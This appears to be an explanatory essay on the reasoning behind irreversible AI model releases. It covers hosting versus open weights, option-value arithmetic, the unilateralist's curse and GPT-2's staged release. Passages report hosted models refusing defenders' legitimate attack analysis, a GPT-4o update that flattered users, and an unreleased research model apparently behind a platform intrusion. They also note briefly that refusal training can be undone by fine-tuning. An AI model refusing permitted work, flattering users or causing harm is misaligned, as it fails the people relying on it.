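# How AI developers have reasoned about irreversible model releases

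## What a developer can and cannot take back after release

Some developers release an artificial intelligence (AI) model by letting the public send requests to it on the company's own computers. Others publish the model's files for anyone to download, run and alter. If a release turns out to be a mistake, a company can switch off a model it runs itself, but it cannot get published files back. For this reason, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, calls publication irreversible.

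The problem became widely known in February 2019, when the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 and held back the largest version for fear of misuse. Since then, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have each had to decide how much control to give up before they knew what people would do with a model. Their evidence has varied widely, from forecasts and laboratory tests to logs of actual use and comparisons with tools already on the market. The value of that evidence depends on what the developer can still do if the evidence proves wrong.

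### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model is a long calculation. It turns a passage of text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and ends with a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and training repeatedly adjusts them until the predictions come close to real text. Everything the finished model can do, from translation to finding flaws in software, depends on the weights. The program that runs the calculation is short and much the same from one model to the next, so anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

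The hardware needed to run a published model varies a great deal. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that the smaller of the two gpt-oss models OpenAI published in 2025 fits in 16 gigabytes of memory. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised processors for its Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. So although a developer loses control of a very large model as soon as it is published, a national laboratory can run it at once and a small hospital only much later, if ever.

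Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It costs little compared with the original training, for which leading developers pay hundreds of millions of dollars. A clinic can fine-tune a model to write medical notes, and speakers of a minority language can adapt one to their own use. Developers also make models refuse dangerous requests by fine-tuning them on examples of refusal. But someone who has the weights can undo the refusals by training the model on examples of compliance, or can delete the filtering code that surrounds it. Refusals won't stop a determined person, but they still have some use after publication because many people have neither the skill nor the wish to remove them.

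### Five forms of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options on a scale from fully closed to fully open. Five forms of release matter for what a developer can undo, and the big difference is between the third and fourth rows of the table.

| Form of release | Log use | Patch | Ban a user | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
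| Hosted access for a few | Yes | Yes, for all users at once | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted access for all | Yes | Yes, for all users at once | Yes, though people open new accounts | Yes, at a cost to customers |
| Gated weights | No | Only by offering a new version | Only from later downloads | No |
| Open weights | No | Only by offering a new version | No | No |

A developer that uses a model only internally keeps every power over it, but someone could still steal the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but they report research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-equipped attackers. A model can also do damage without being released. Commey recounts a July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, which OpenAI's own investigation traced mainly to a research model that the company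 had never released.

With hosted access, users send requests over the internet and receive answers, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A developer can limit this access to a short list of customers, so that it knows who is sending each request. Anthropic has done this with its Mythos models, and when it launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, it planned to widen access through a programme for trusted users.

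Opening hosted access to everyone removes that knowledge but leaves the controls in place. The first of these is logging, because a developer cannot respond to misuse it has not seen. For Fable 5, the general-use sibling of Mythos 5, Anthropic required that customer data be kept for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get around the safeguards. A developer can also patch a hosted model quickly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts how the company updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025, found that the update flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and began to reverse it on 28 April. Users did not have to do anything, but the rollback could not undo the conversations they had already had with the updated model.

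A developer can also withdraw a hosted model entirely and later restore it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it moved that day to shut off both models for every customer (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Access returned on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), after Anthropic had added an automated filter against the technique behind the government's concern. The company said the filter worked in over 99% of cases (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

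A developer that hosts its model cannot take back output that users have already received, including answers that a competitor might use to train its own model (distillation).

With gated weights, the developer sends the model files only to approved applicants. This makes access harder for casual users, but each recipient holds a full copy, and one careless recipient is enough to leak it. Solaiman judges gating unreliable as a technical mechanism because the developer cannot see whether recipients share passwords or pass the files on.

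Anyone can download open weights without applying for access, so a developer can lose the chance to withdraw them within hours. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then, several people had downloaded the files and uploaded them elsewhere, as 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Platforms can take down such copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to many casual misusers, but this does not stop anyone who looks harder. The developer also cannot make people install a corrected version. Zhang (2026) similarly argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that a developer can update filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down only if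 it has not made the weights public.

Copies of a released model cannot be recalled, but the harm they do may not be permanent. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an essay about such decisions in general, treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends partly on whether the effects fade by themselves. Copies of GPT-2 will exist indefinitely, but a fraudster in 2026 has little reason to choose a text generator from 2019. If a model enabled a catastrophe, however, that harm would remain even if the model quickly went out of date.

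### The decisions by date

- February to November 2019: OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes, the largest 264 days after the announcement.
- June 2020: OpenAI offered GPT-3 as a hosted service and kept the weights.
- February and March 2023: Meta sent LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, and copies leaked to the public.
- July 2024: Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 on the day it announced the model.
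- January 2025: DeepSeek published R1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, under a permissive licence.
- August 2025: OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.
- April 2026: Anthropic gave a small number of organisations hosted access to Claude Mythos Preview.
- June 2026: Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public, withdrew it under the government's order and restored it on 1 July.
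- June 2026: OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.
- July 2026: Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after opening hosted access.

The two restricted American launches of 2026 soon changed form. Anthropic went from giving a handful of organisations access to releasing a public version in under three months, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

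### What waiting is worth

Economists worked out how to reason about irreversible decisions under uncertainty long before AI developers had models to release. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered activities whose environmental damage is uncertain, such as building on wild land. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis approves a project if its expected gains exceed its expected losses. Arrow and Fisher showed that in some important cases uncertainty lowers the net benefit of the activity, so an efficient policy will generally restrict it. Because a valley can't be restored once it is built on, leaving it alone for now lets a society use what it learns in the meantime to decide whether to build.

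This is option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Economists often call it "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from an older idea that depends on people's dislike of risk. Arrow and Fisher's argument works even for someone who cares only about average outcomes. The OECD adds a condition that matters a good deal for AI, which is that there must be an opportunity to learn as well as uncertainty and irreversibility.

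An example with invented numbers illustrates the condition. A developer has finished a model and is planning over two periods. Society gains 10 in each period that the weights are public. There is a 0.15 probability that the model is dangerous, in which case releasing the weights causes a one-time harm of 100.

Publishing now is worth 20 − 0.15 × 100 = 5, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. If the developer instead waits one period and learns for certain whether the model is dangerous, it will publish only if the model is safe, which is worth 0.85 × 10 = 8.5. Waiting is therefore better, even though it gives up one period of benefit. If the developer waits and learns nothing, publishing in the second period would bring a benefit of 10 and an expected harm of 15, a net loss of 5. The developer would do better not to publish at all, which makes waiting worth 0, so the entire 8.5 in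 the earlier case comes from the information.

Option value changes the decision only when the probability of danger is between about 11% and 20%. Below that range, publishing at once beats waiting, even if waiting would reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous. Above it, publishing at once loses money on average, which is reason enough to reject it without considering option value. In practice, few developers could say with any confidence whether their model's probability of danger was 8% or 18%.

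Learning from tests is rarely perfect either. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If the tests catch a dangerous model only some of the time, the developer will sometimes publish one after a clean result. The 8.5 falls as the tests miss more dangerous models, and on the numbers above, waiting for the tests is better than publishing at once only if they catch more than roughly three in four.

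Waiting is worth less if a rival might publish an equivalent model, unchecked, at the end of the first period. If that happens, the second period's benefit still arrives, but so does the harm if the model is dangerous, and waiting is worth 10 − 15 = −5 instead of 8.5. If the probability of this is *q*, waiting is worth 8.5 − 13.5*q*, which falls below the 5 from immediate publication once *q* exceeds about 0.26. The harm that a release adds to what is already available is called marginal risk. Developers who justify a release by what others have, or soon will have, are relying on a high *q*, which is also the number that a company eager to publish has most reason to overstate.

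A single *q* does not show which groups get the substitute. Commey's model gives each group its own rate of finding one, by theft, by independent development or from a foreign release. The chance that a group has a substitute by time *t* is 1 − *e*^(−λ*t*), where λ is the group's rate. Commey's illustrative rate for well-resourced attackers is 0.95 a year, which means an average wait of just over a year. If rivals published at that rate, *q* would pass 0.26 in a little under four months. The main result is that restriction gives sophisticated attackers a head start over defenders exactly when the attackers find substitutes faster. In one of Commey's other cases, defenders have the better alternative routes, and publication adds about 3.7 times as much capability to the attackers as to the defenders. Amateurs with no alternative route gain nearly everything from publication, whatever the sophisticated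 groups already have.

Commey also examines a different reason to delay release, which is to let selected defenders repair their systems first. Defenders get an exclusive head start only if they finish before attackers obtain a substitute for the model. If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, a one-year delay gives defenders that head start about 11% of the time, and an endless delay would hardly improve the odds.

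Hosted access lets a developer gain some of the benefits of release while learning whether the model is dangerous. Suppose hosting brings a benefit of 6 in the first period, less than the 10 from open weights because some users need the files themselves. If the model is dangerous, the harm under hosting is limited to 10 because the developer can shut the service down. By the end of the period, the developer knows whether the model is dangerous. The first period is then worth 6 − 0.15 × 10 = 4.5, and the informed choice that follows is worth 8.5 as before. The total of 13 is higher than the value of either publishing or waiting.

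That holds if the weights stay secure. If they leak during the first period, with probability *L*, the developer loses the informed choice and gets the −5 instead, so hosting is worth 13 − 13.5*L*. Once *L* exceeds one third, withholding the model would have been better. This comparison assumes that a withheld model cannot leak, so *L* is the extra risk that hosting creates. Leaks do occur on this timescale. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, intending to publish the weights later, and Solaiman records that they leaked after 12 days.

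Hosting also fares better under competition. With a rival and no leak, it is worth 13 − 13.5*q*, which exceeds the value of immediate publication until *q* reaches about 0.59. Unsurprisingly, developers worried about both danger and delay have tended to choose it. Anthropic gave similar reasoning for the biology safeguards on Fable 5. It launched the model with a filter it knew was too broad and refined the filter afterwards, because holding the model back until the filter was ready would have delayed users' access by weeks or months. The weak point in the example is the assumption that a period of hosting reveals the truth. Users who encounter filters and know they are being logged may behave differently from people with a private copy.

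### When many groups can release

So far *q* has been a given. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) offers one explanation of why *q* may be high even when every group means well. Suppose that several groups can each take a step that affects everybody, and that each acts if its own honest estimate of the step's value is positive. The estimates contain errors. If the step is actually harmful, most groups will see that, but the step will still happen if the most optimistic group overestimates its value enough to think it is positive. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

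In their model, the true value of a step is *V*, each of *N* groups estimates it as *V* plus a random error, and *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors. The probability that at least one group takes a harmful step is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*. If the true value is −1 and the typical error is 1, a single group would take the step about 16% of the time. At least one of four groups would take it about half the time, and at least one of ten over 80% of the time. No one in the model is selfish or biased. The problem is worst for irreversible steps. It is milder for steps that people can undo, though undoing them still wastes effort. One historical example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a few rabbits to Australia for sport in 1859 and thought they could do little harm.

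The curse reduces the value of waiting. If three other groups each have a 10% chance of publishing an equivalent model in the next period, *q* is already 27%, and on the invented numbers above even a careful developer should publish at once. Each group's readiness to release gives the others a reason to release too.

AI developers fit the theoretical model imperfectly. They read one another's test results and share many assumptions, so their errors are less independent than the formula requires, which weakens the effect. The model also leaves out their commercial reasons to publish, which strengthen the effect.

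Bostrom and colleagues propose that groups in this position hold back more than their own judgement suggests. The groups can pool evidence before anyone acts, although sharing it can sometimes be dangerous in itself. Without communicating, each group can instead judge the value of acting as if its own estimate were the highest, because its decision changes the outcome only in that case. In a version of the model where actions are as likely to be good as bad, a lone group should act on any positive estimate, but a group that is one of four should act only if its estimate exceeds 1, which is the size of a typical error.

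By the same mathematics, good initiatives fail too often when every party must agree, because the most pessimistic one decides. A release that needed approval from the developer, a government and an outside tester would run that risk. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, goes further and defends unilateral action in general, noting that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. This objection is stronger against a general rule of deference than against caution over irreversible steps, because one bad case could be large enough to outweigh a good average record.

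### What withholding costs

In the worked example, the only loss from waiting is one period of benefit, which probably understates the harm of delay. If a delay also did lasting damage worth more than 3.5, immediate publication would again be the better choice, even with perfect learning and no rivals.

Research is the clearest example of what may be lost for good when a developer withholds a model's weights. People outside the company can study a hosted model only through the requests the company permits, which Solaiman says limits their ability to find flaws and biases and to make discoveries. Bengio and colleagues add that regions with little money for AI depend on open weights to take part in its development at all. Some of this work is only delayed until the weights are released, but a research group that has closed for lack of a model to study does not reopen then.

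A company that alone decides who may use a powerful model, and for what, gains influence over the direction of the field and over which values the system reflects. Solaiman treats the concentration of that influence as a harm to weigh against misuse. The company's control includes the power to withdraw the model. *Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, argues that the 18-day shutdown of June 2026 drew attention to a "kill switch" in the US government's hands and helped Chinese developers of open-weight models. The shutdown gave foreign customers a reason to want a model that nobody could switch off, though it is harder to say how many acted on it.

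Safeguards on hosted models can also hinder the people they are meant to protect. After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, which refused because the material contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events with an open-weight model on their own machines. We cannot infer from one incident how often this happens, and Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models while having a vetted open-weight model in reserve.

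Commey tries to combine all these losses in one calculation, including a one-off loss from publishing something no one can recall and a smaller or larger one-off loss from central control, for instance if someone breaks into the provider or a government captures it. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with default safeguards were best in 43.6%, a period of defenders-only access followed by publication in 31.3%, and permanent controlled access in 18.3%. Open weights with minimal restrictions were best in the rest. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities. The share for controlled access fell to 7.7% when Commey narrowed the range of assumptions and rose to 32.3% when the range was wider.

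These consequences affect developers unevenly. A company that sells hosted access keeps its subscription income by withholding weights, whether or not the delay protects anyone. A company that publishes weights can undercut a competitor's product or set a technical standard while people outside the company suffer the harm from misuse. Commey concludes that a laboratory's ranking of the options is a poor guide to the public interest, and this applies to cautious laboratories as much as to open ones.

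## Forecasts, surveys and forum monitoring in the staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (or weights), on 14 February 2019. OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given a sentence or two, the model could continue in the same style for a page or more. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI estimated that the model produced reasonable text in about half of its attempts on familiar subjects such as Brexit. In other attempts, it repeated itself or described fires burning under water.

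OpenAI imagined four malicious uses of GPT-2: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake social media posts, and automating spam and phishing. Its only supporting demonstration was a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, which could write a review for a given star rating. The rest was a forecast, for which OpenAI gave no probabilities or estimate of the damage.

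OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, along with a technical paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure it was right, and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months.

OpenAI also admitted that other researchers were able to reproduce the model and publish the result. It argued that withholding the model would limit how many organisations could do so at first, and would give people in AI more time to discuss the implications of such systems. So from the first day, the company claimed only to be delaying the spread of the technology.

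### The dispute over withholding

In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), written the next day, Jeremy Howard estimated how long the delay might last. Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, had helped develop some of the methods behind such models. OpenAI's previous model had taken a month to train on eight graphics processors, and GPT-2 was about ten times larger, so he estimated that training it in a month would take 80. Renting them would cost about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. He expected a replica in a couple of months at the earliest.

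Howard thought a couple of months' warning was worth having. He compared publication without warning to a "zero-day", a security flaw that attackers can exploit before anyone has prepared for it. But a government trying to disrupt an election could easily find $100,000, while many of the people who might build defences could not. He ended up undecided, because publishing would bring misuse sooner but withholding would leave fewer defences.

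Many academic specialists in language processing criticized OpenAI. According to Howard, their most common complaints were that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to generate publicity. The model was mostly a larger version of one OpenAI had already published, but Howard replied that the hard part of developing a technology is often showing that it can be done. If he was right, the announcement had already revealed something valuable, and no later decision about the weights could undo that.

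OpenAI had let a few journalists, but not academics, use the full model before the announcement, which made the charge of publicity-seeking easier to believe. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI had offered a bullet-point list of dangers instead of a rigorous risk assessment, and that outsiders could not assess the risks without the model. It also rejected the term "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. In that field, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the vendor, waits for a repair and then publishes. No vendor could repair society's vulnerability to fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for publication. EFF feared that other private laboratories would now feel free to publish less, and asked OpenAI to give the full model to academics, if not to everyone.

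Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient. His main worry was fake grass-roots support. Campaigners who faked public comments had either copied one template, which investigators could spot, or paid people to write, which was slow and expensive. GPT-2 could produce any number of short, varied comments cheaply. Zelikman also expected a replica within months, and he conceded that the companies and governments with the most to gain from misuse could build their own. He still thought it was worth withholding the model, because doing so gave lawmakers a chance to respond and let researchers argue about publication while the stakes were fairly low.

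OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, gave a similar answer that August. He said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that anyone who hoped to build much more powerful AI would need past examples of how to handle risky research, and that the field had to create them where none existed. This argument defends the decision as practice and would hold even if GPT-2 were harmless, so it is not evidence that the model was dangerous.

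### Staged release and partner agreements

In May 2019 OpenAI published the second model, with 355 million parameters, and described two mechanisms it hoped to use again. The first was staged release, in which a developer publishes a family of models from smallest to largest and pauses after each one to study its properties and how people use it. The second was sharing the larger models privately with outside researchers who could study their dangers.

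OpenAI listed the factors it had weighed in publishing the second model:

- how easily different users could get coherent text from each size of model, and how much human help that took
- how likely other groups were to replicate and publish a similar model, and when
- evidence of actual use, and experts' inferences about uses nobody could observe
- proofs of concept such as the review generator
- demand for beneficial uses
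- the advice of experts and of people the models might affect

OpenAI gave no weights for these factors and said it remained uncertain about some of them. Replication seems to have mattered a lot. OpenAI judged the second model riskier than the first but substantially less risky than the full one, and believed that many groups could already train a model as capable as the second. In the previous section's terms, it was arguing that the marginal risk was low.

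Staged release keeps some option value because the developer can still withhold the larger models after releasing the small one. The method works only if the small model is dangerous in the same ways as the large one, and if misuse becomes visible before the next stage, which for GPT-2 came about three months later. The developer must also be willing to stop. In August, OpenAI said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the third model could change its plan to publish the fourth, but it did not say how much misuse that would take.

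OpenAI partnered with four institutions. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model, the University of Oregon examined its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting its output. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account of the process, summarises the standard agreement. A partner could use the model only for approved research and could not pass it on. It had to report every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it for publication. OpenAI could forbid publication, but only on safety grounds. The agreement limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's.

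These terms partly met EFF's request for academic access, but they let the company veto research into its own product. They also took a long time to negotiate. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that every additional partner makes a hack or a leak more likely.

### How credible readers found the text

The Cornell surveys were OpenAI's most direct evidence on fake news. Sarah Kreps, a professor of government, and Miles McCain, founder of Politiwatch, describe the first survey in *Not Your Father's Bots*, reprinted in Majalla. They gave GPT-2 the first two paragraphs of a New York Times report on a seized North Korean ship, generated 20 continuations, and picked the three most convincing, as a propagandist would. Each of 500 respondents then read the opening paragraphs followed by either one of these continuations or the rest of the real article.

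Of the people who read the real article, 83% found it credible, compared with 72% for the best of the three fakes and 58% for the worst. About a quarter of the real article's readers said they would share it on social media, and this proportion varied little between the groups.

In August OpenAI cited the 72% and 83% and said such results made it generally more cautious about releasing language models. In the same post it released the third model, with 774 million parameters. The survey was also an odd argument for withholding the largest model, since Kreps and McCain had deliberately used a version that anyone could already download. Their result showed that a patient person could produce convincing fakes with the public model, but not how much the withheld model would add.

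Kreps and McCain took up that question in a later survey, written up in October. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of the same article. This time nobody picked the best stories, and a program only removed stray advertisements and similar text. For each model, 200 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain added up the three ratings and scaled the total from 1 to 10.

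| OpenAI's release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Mean credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Not in the survey |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

The gap between the two largest models was not statistically significant. When OpenAI published the full model in November, it said the small increase made it more inclined to do so. OpenAI had treated the surveys as a reason for caution in August, when it compared the model's text with a newspaper's, and treated them as a reason for release in November, when it compared the full model with a smaller one that was already public. Both readings are fair, but the first is about how close the text came to real news and the second is about how much the full model added.

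Judging each model only against the previous one has a weakness as a general method, because a developer can end up releasing a much more capable model through a series of steps that each look small. By the survey's measure, the big improvement came with the 774-million-parameter model, which OpenAI had released in August, so the final model looked like a small step.

The average score also matters less to a propagandist who hand-picks the best stories than to a spammer who sends out everything. Of the 200 people who read the largest model's stories, 19 gave one a perfect score, compared with 14 for the next-largest model. Solaiman and colleagues say that the largest model's advantage lay mainly in its best texts. Kreps and McCain thought the difference in averages would probably become significant with more respondents.

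Even a believable story may not change anyone's mind. In experiments published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) found that reading GPT-2's texts did little to alter people's views on policy. Miles Brundage, the third author, was at OpenAI. Kreps and McCain were not very reassured by this finding. In *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, published by Brookings, they point out that Russia's propagandists in 2016 had aimed to deepen existing divisions, and that a flood of fake text could make people stop listening altogether. They approved of OpenAI's delay.

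### Extremist text and the limits of detection

The Middlebury researchers tested what someone could do with the weights. They collected writing from four extremist positions (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist), fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on each collection, and compared the words and topics in the output. The models quickly learned the vocabulary of their sources, and their output mostly matched the intended ideology. It occasionally did not, for example when a source had repeated its opponents' arguments in order to rebut them.

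The finding showed that extremist groups could misuse GPT-2 by fine-tuning it, but not that any group wanted to or would gain much from doing so. It also applied to models OpenAI had already released, because fine-tuning requires a model's weights, and by August anyone could download the weights of three versions. OpenAI included the finding in the results it published with the full model in November.

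If platforms could reliably recognise machine-written text, publishing the model would be less risky. OpenAI's best detector identified the largest model's text with about 95% accuracy, in a test where half the passages were machine-written. In August OpenAI had said a working system would probably need accuracy between 99.9% and 99.99%.

A hypothetical example shows why 95% accuracy is far too low. Suppose 10,000 of a platform's million posts are machine-generated, and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It will catch 9,500 of the machine-generated posts but also flag 49,500 posts written by people, so most of its flags will be wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990.

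Detection would also be harder in real conditions than in the test. The detector was less accurate on short passages, and exceeded about 90% accuracy only once a text reached roughly 70 words. Text from larger models was harder to detect, with a simple detector's accuracy falling from 88% for the smallest GPT-2 to 74% for the largest. Fine-tuning made detection harder still, and an existing detector's accuracy fell steeply on the Middlebury team's extremist text, although the sample was small. The detector still almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so even one or two flagged posts in a hundred from the same account would be grounds for suspicion.

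OpenAI published its detector with the full model, knowing that the detector would also help people practise evading detection. OpenAI recommended combining detectors with human judgement and with other signs of automation, such as how fast an account posts.

### What replication did to the delay

OpenAI had said its staged release was meant to gain time, and how much it gained depended on how quickly other groups progressed. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was the first to attract attention for trying to replicate the full-size model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimates that he spent around 200 hours and €600 to €800, and used a great deal of free computing from a Google research programme. He had never worked with this type of model before. He planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

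Leahy changed his mind about releasing his copy of GPT-2 after talking with other researchers, including some at OpenAI. His model had also turned out to be poor. It scored 109.47 on a test of predicting the last word of a long passage, compared with 8.63 for GPT-2 (lower is better). In his *Addendum*, Leahy wrote that he doubted it was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2. He still held it back, because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model and because releasing it would undermine his argument for caution.

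In August, two master's students at Brown University published the weights of their own replication of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes a model with the full 1.5 billion parameters that scored about as well as OpenAI's on most tests. The students had no experience of language modelling and adapted code that another university had published. They put the cost of the computing, which Google provided, at about $50,000, almost exactly what Howard had estimated the day after OpenAI's announcement. They justified the release by arguing that many other people could replicate the model and that large models were the best available tool for spotting fake text.

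OpenAI had been in touch with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. As in the model by Bostrom and colleagues, the restraint of most groups stopped mattering once one decided to release its model. Solaiman and colleagues report that OpenAI was largely unable to find out how far replication efforts had got, while Gokaslan and colleagues say they tried several times to reach GPT-2's creators and failed.

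The delay therefore lasted about six months. Groups at Facebook and several universities used some of that time to study how to detect generated text. One team built a tool that highlights suspiciously predictable words, which raised untrained readers' success at spotting fakes from 54% to 72%. But Cohen, one of the Brown students, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the full model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chip company Nvidia, thought staged release was of little use for a model so easy to copy but saw value in the precedent.

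In OpenAI's own report, Solaiman and colleagues concede that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because the company had described its method and released smaller versions, and motivated groups could replicate the results. By November other developers had published larger models. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release. In those last months, withholding the weights protected very little, so it hardly mattered that publishing them was irreversible.

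### Grover and CTRL

Two other teams faced the same choice that year with models of similar power. Rowan Zellers and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, built a fake news generator called Grover to study how to detect its output. They found that Grover itself was the best detector of its articles. With 5,000 examples to learn from, the largest Grover reached 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best existing alternatives. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), they concluded that releasing such a generator was safe and perhaps imperative.

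Zellers's team let anyone download the smaller versions of Grover and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams that had applied for it. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers argues that Grover could not yet write a whole article without obvious faults, and that a propagandist would need a lot of human labour to keep it on message. He adds that training the largest version had cost only $35,000, so a serious adversary would rather build a bigger model than use Grover. He acknowledges that checking every applicant took a long time and that his team had made up the rules without consulting anyone.

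OpenAI disagreed with part of this. Its 95%-accurate detector was built on a model that cannot write fluent text, and it outperformed a detector built on a GPT-2 of the same size. So defenders did not necessarily need the generator itself, although OpenAI had trained its detector on the generator's output. Solaiman and colleagues add that publishing a model enables misuse as well as defence, and that no defence is impenetrable.

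Salesforce, a business-software company, went further than either in September 2019, when it published every version of CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters that lets users choose the style and subject of the text. In *CTRL* (2019), Nitish Shirish Keskar and colleagues defend the release by appealing to scientific openness and to historical evidence that voluntary moratoriums govern technologies with many uses poorly. Before the release, they had the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profit groups, review the decision. They also imagined a range of possible misuses but deliberately did not assign probabilities to them, because they thought risk assessments based on disputed assumptions had a bad record of predicting the most serious effects of new inventions.

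Salesforce's remaining precautions came after the release. It attached a code of conduct, which it admitted had no legal force, and asked users to email it about how they were using the model. Keskar and colleagues compare this to monitoring a product once it is on the market, because most uses of an invention are hard to foresee. But a drug company that discovers a side effect can withdraw the drug, whereas Salesforce could only have published a warning. People with bad intentions were also unlikely to write in. Much like the Brown students, Salesforce argued in *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* that security researchers need access to dangerous tools to guard against them.

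All three developers expected replication and feared similar misuse. They disagreed about whether a few months' delay would help defenders more than early access to the weights, and none had measured this.

### What the forums could reveal

Finally, OpenAI looked for evidence that people were misusing the models it had already published. Solaiman and colleagues divide potential wrongdoers into three tiers. The first consists of people with little skill or money, some with an ideology and some merely curious. People in the second can program moderately well and might build a tool for producing spam. The third consists of skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as those working for governments.

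OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised harassment. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly soon after the announcement, which it attributed to press coverage. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the people involved showed little technical understanding. Some discussed using the model for spam and phishing, but OpenAI found none of them writing code for it. In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

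Forum monitoring provided some evidence about amateurs, who often plan in public. If GPT-2 had been easy for them to misuse, somebody would probably have boasted about it. OpenAI reasonably concluded that the threat from less skilled people was less immediate than it had thought.

Forum monitoring reveals much less about the third tier, the groups OpenAI considered most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, because they do not announce their plans on forums. The company said that it could not devote significant resources to countering them, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. In another hypothetical example, OpenAI initially sees a 20% chance of a serious campaign by amateurs and a 20% chance of one by a state. If monitoring would uncover an amateur campaign 60% of the time and a state campaign 5% of the time, finding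 nothing lowers the first probability to about 9% and the second to about 19%.

Weak detectors made this worse. Anyone looking for misuse on social media, where it would do harm, would have had to recognise text as GPT-2's, and OpenAI had just concluded that nobody could do this reliably. A successful campaign of fake comments would therefore have looked like comments from many real people.

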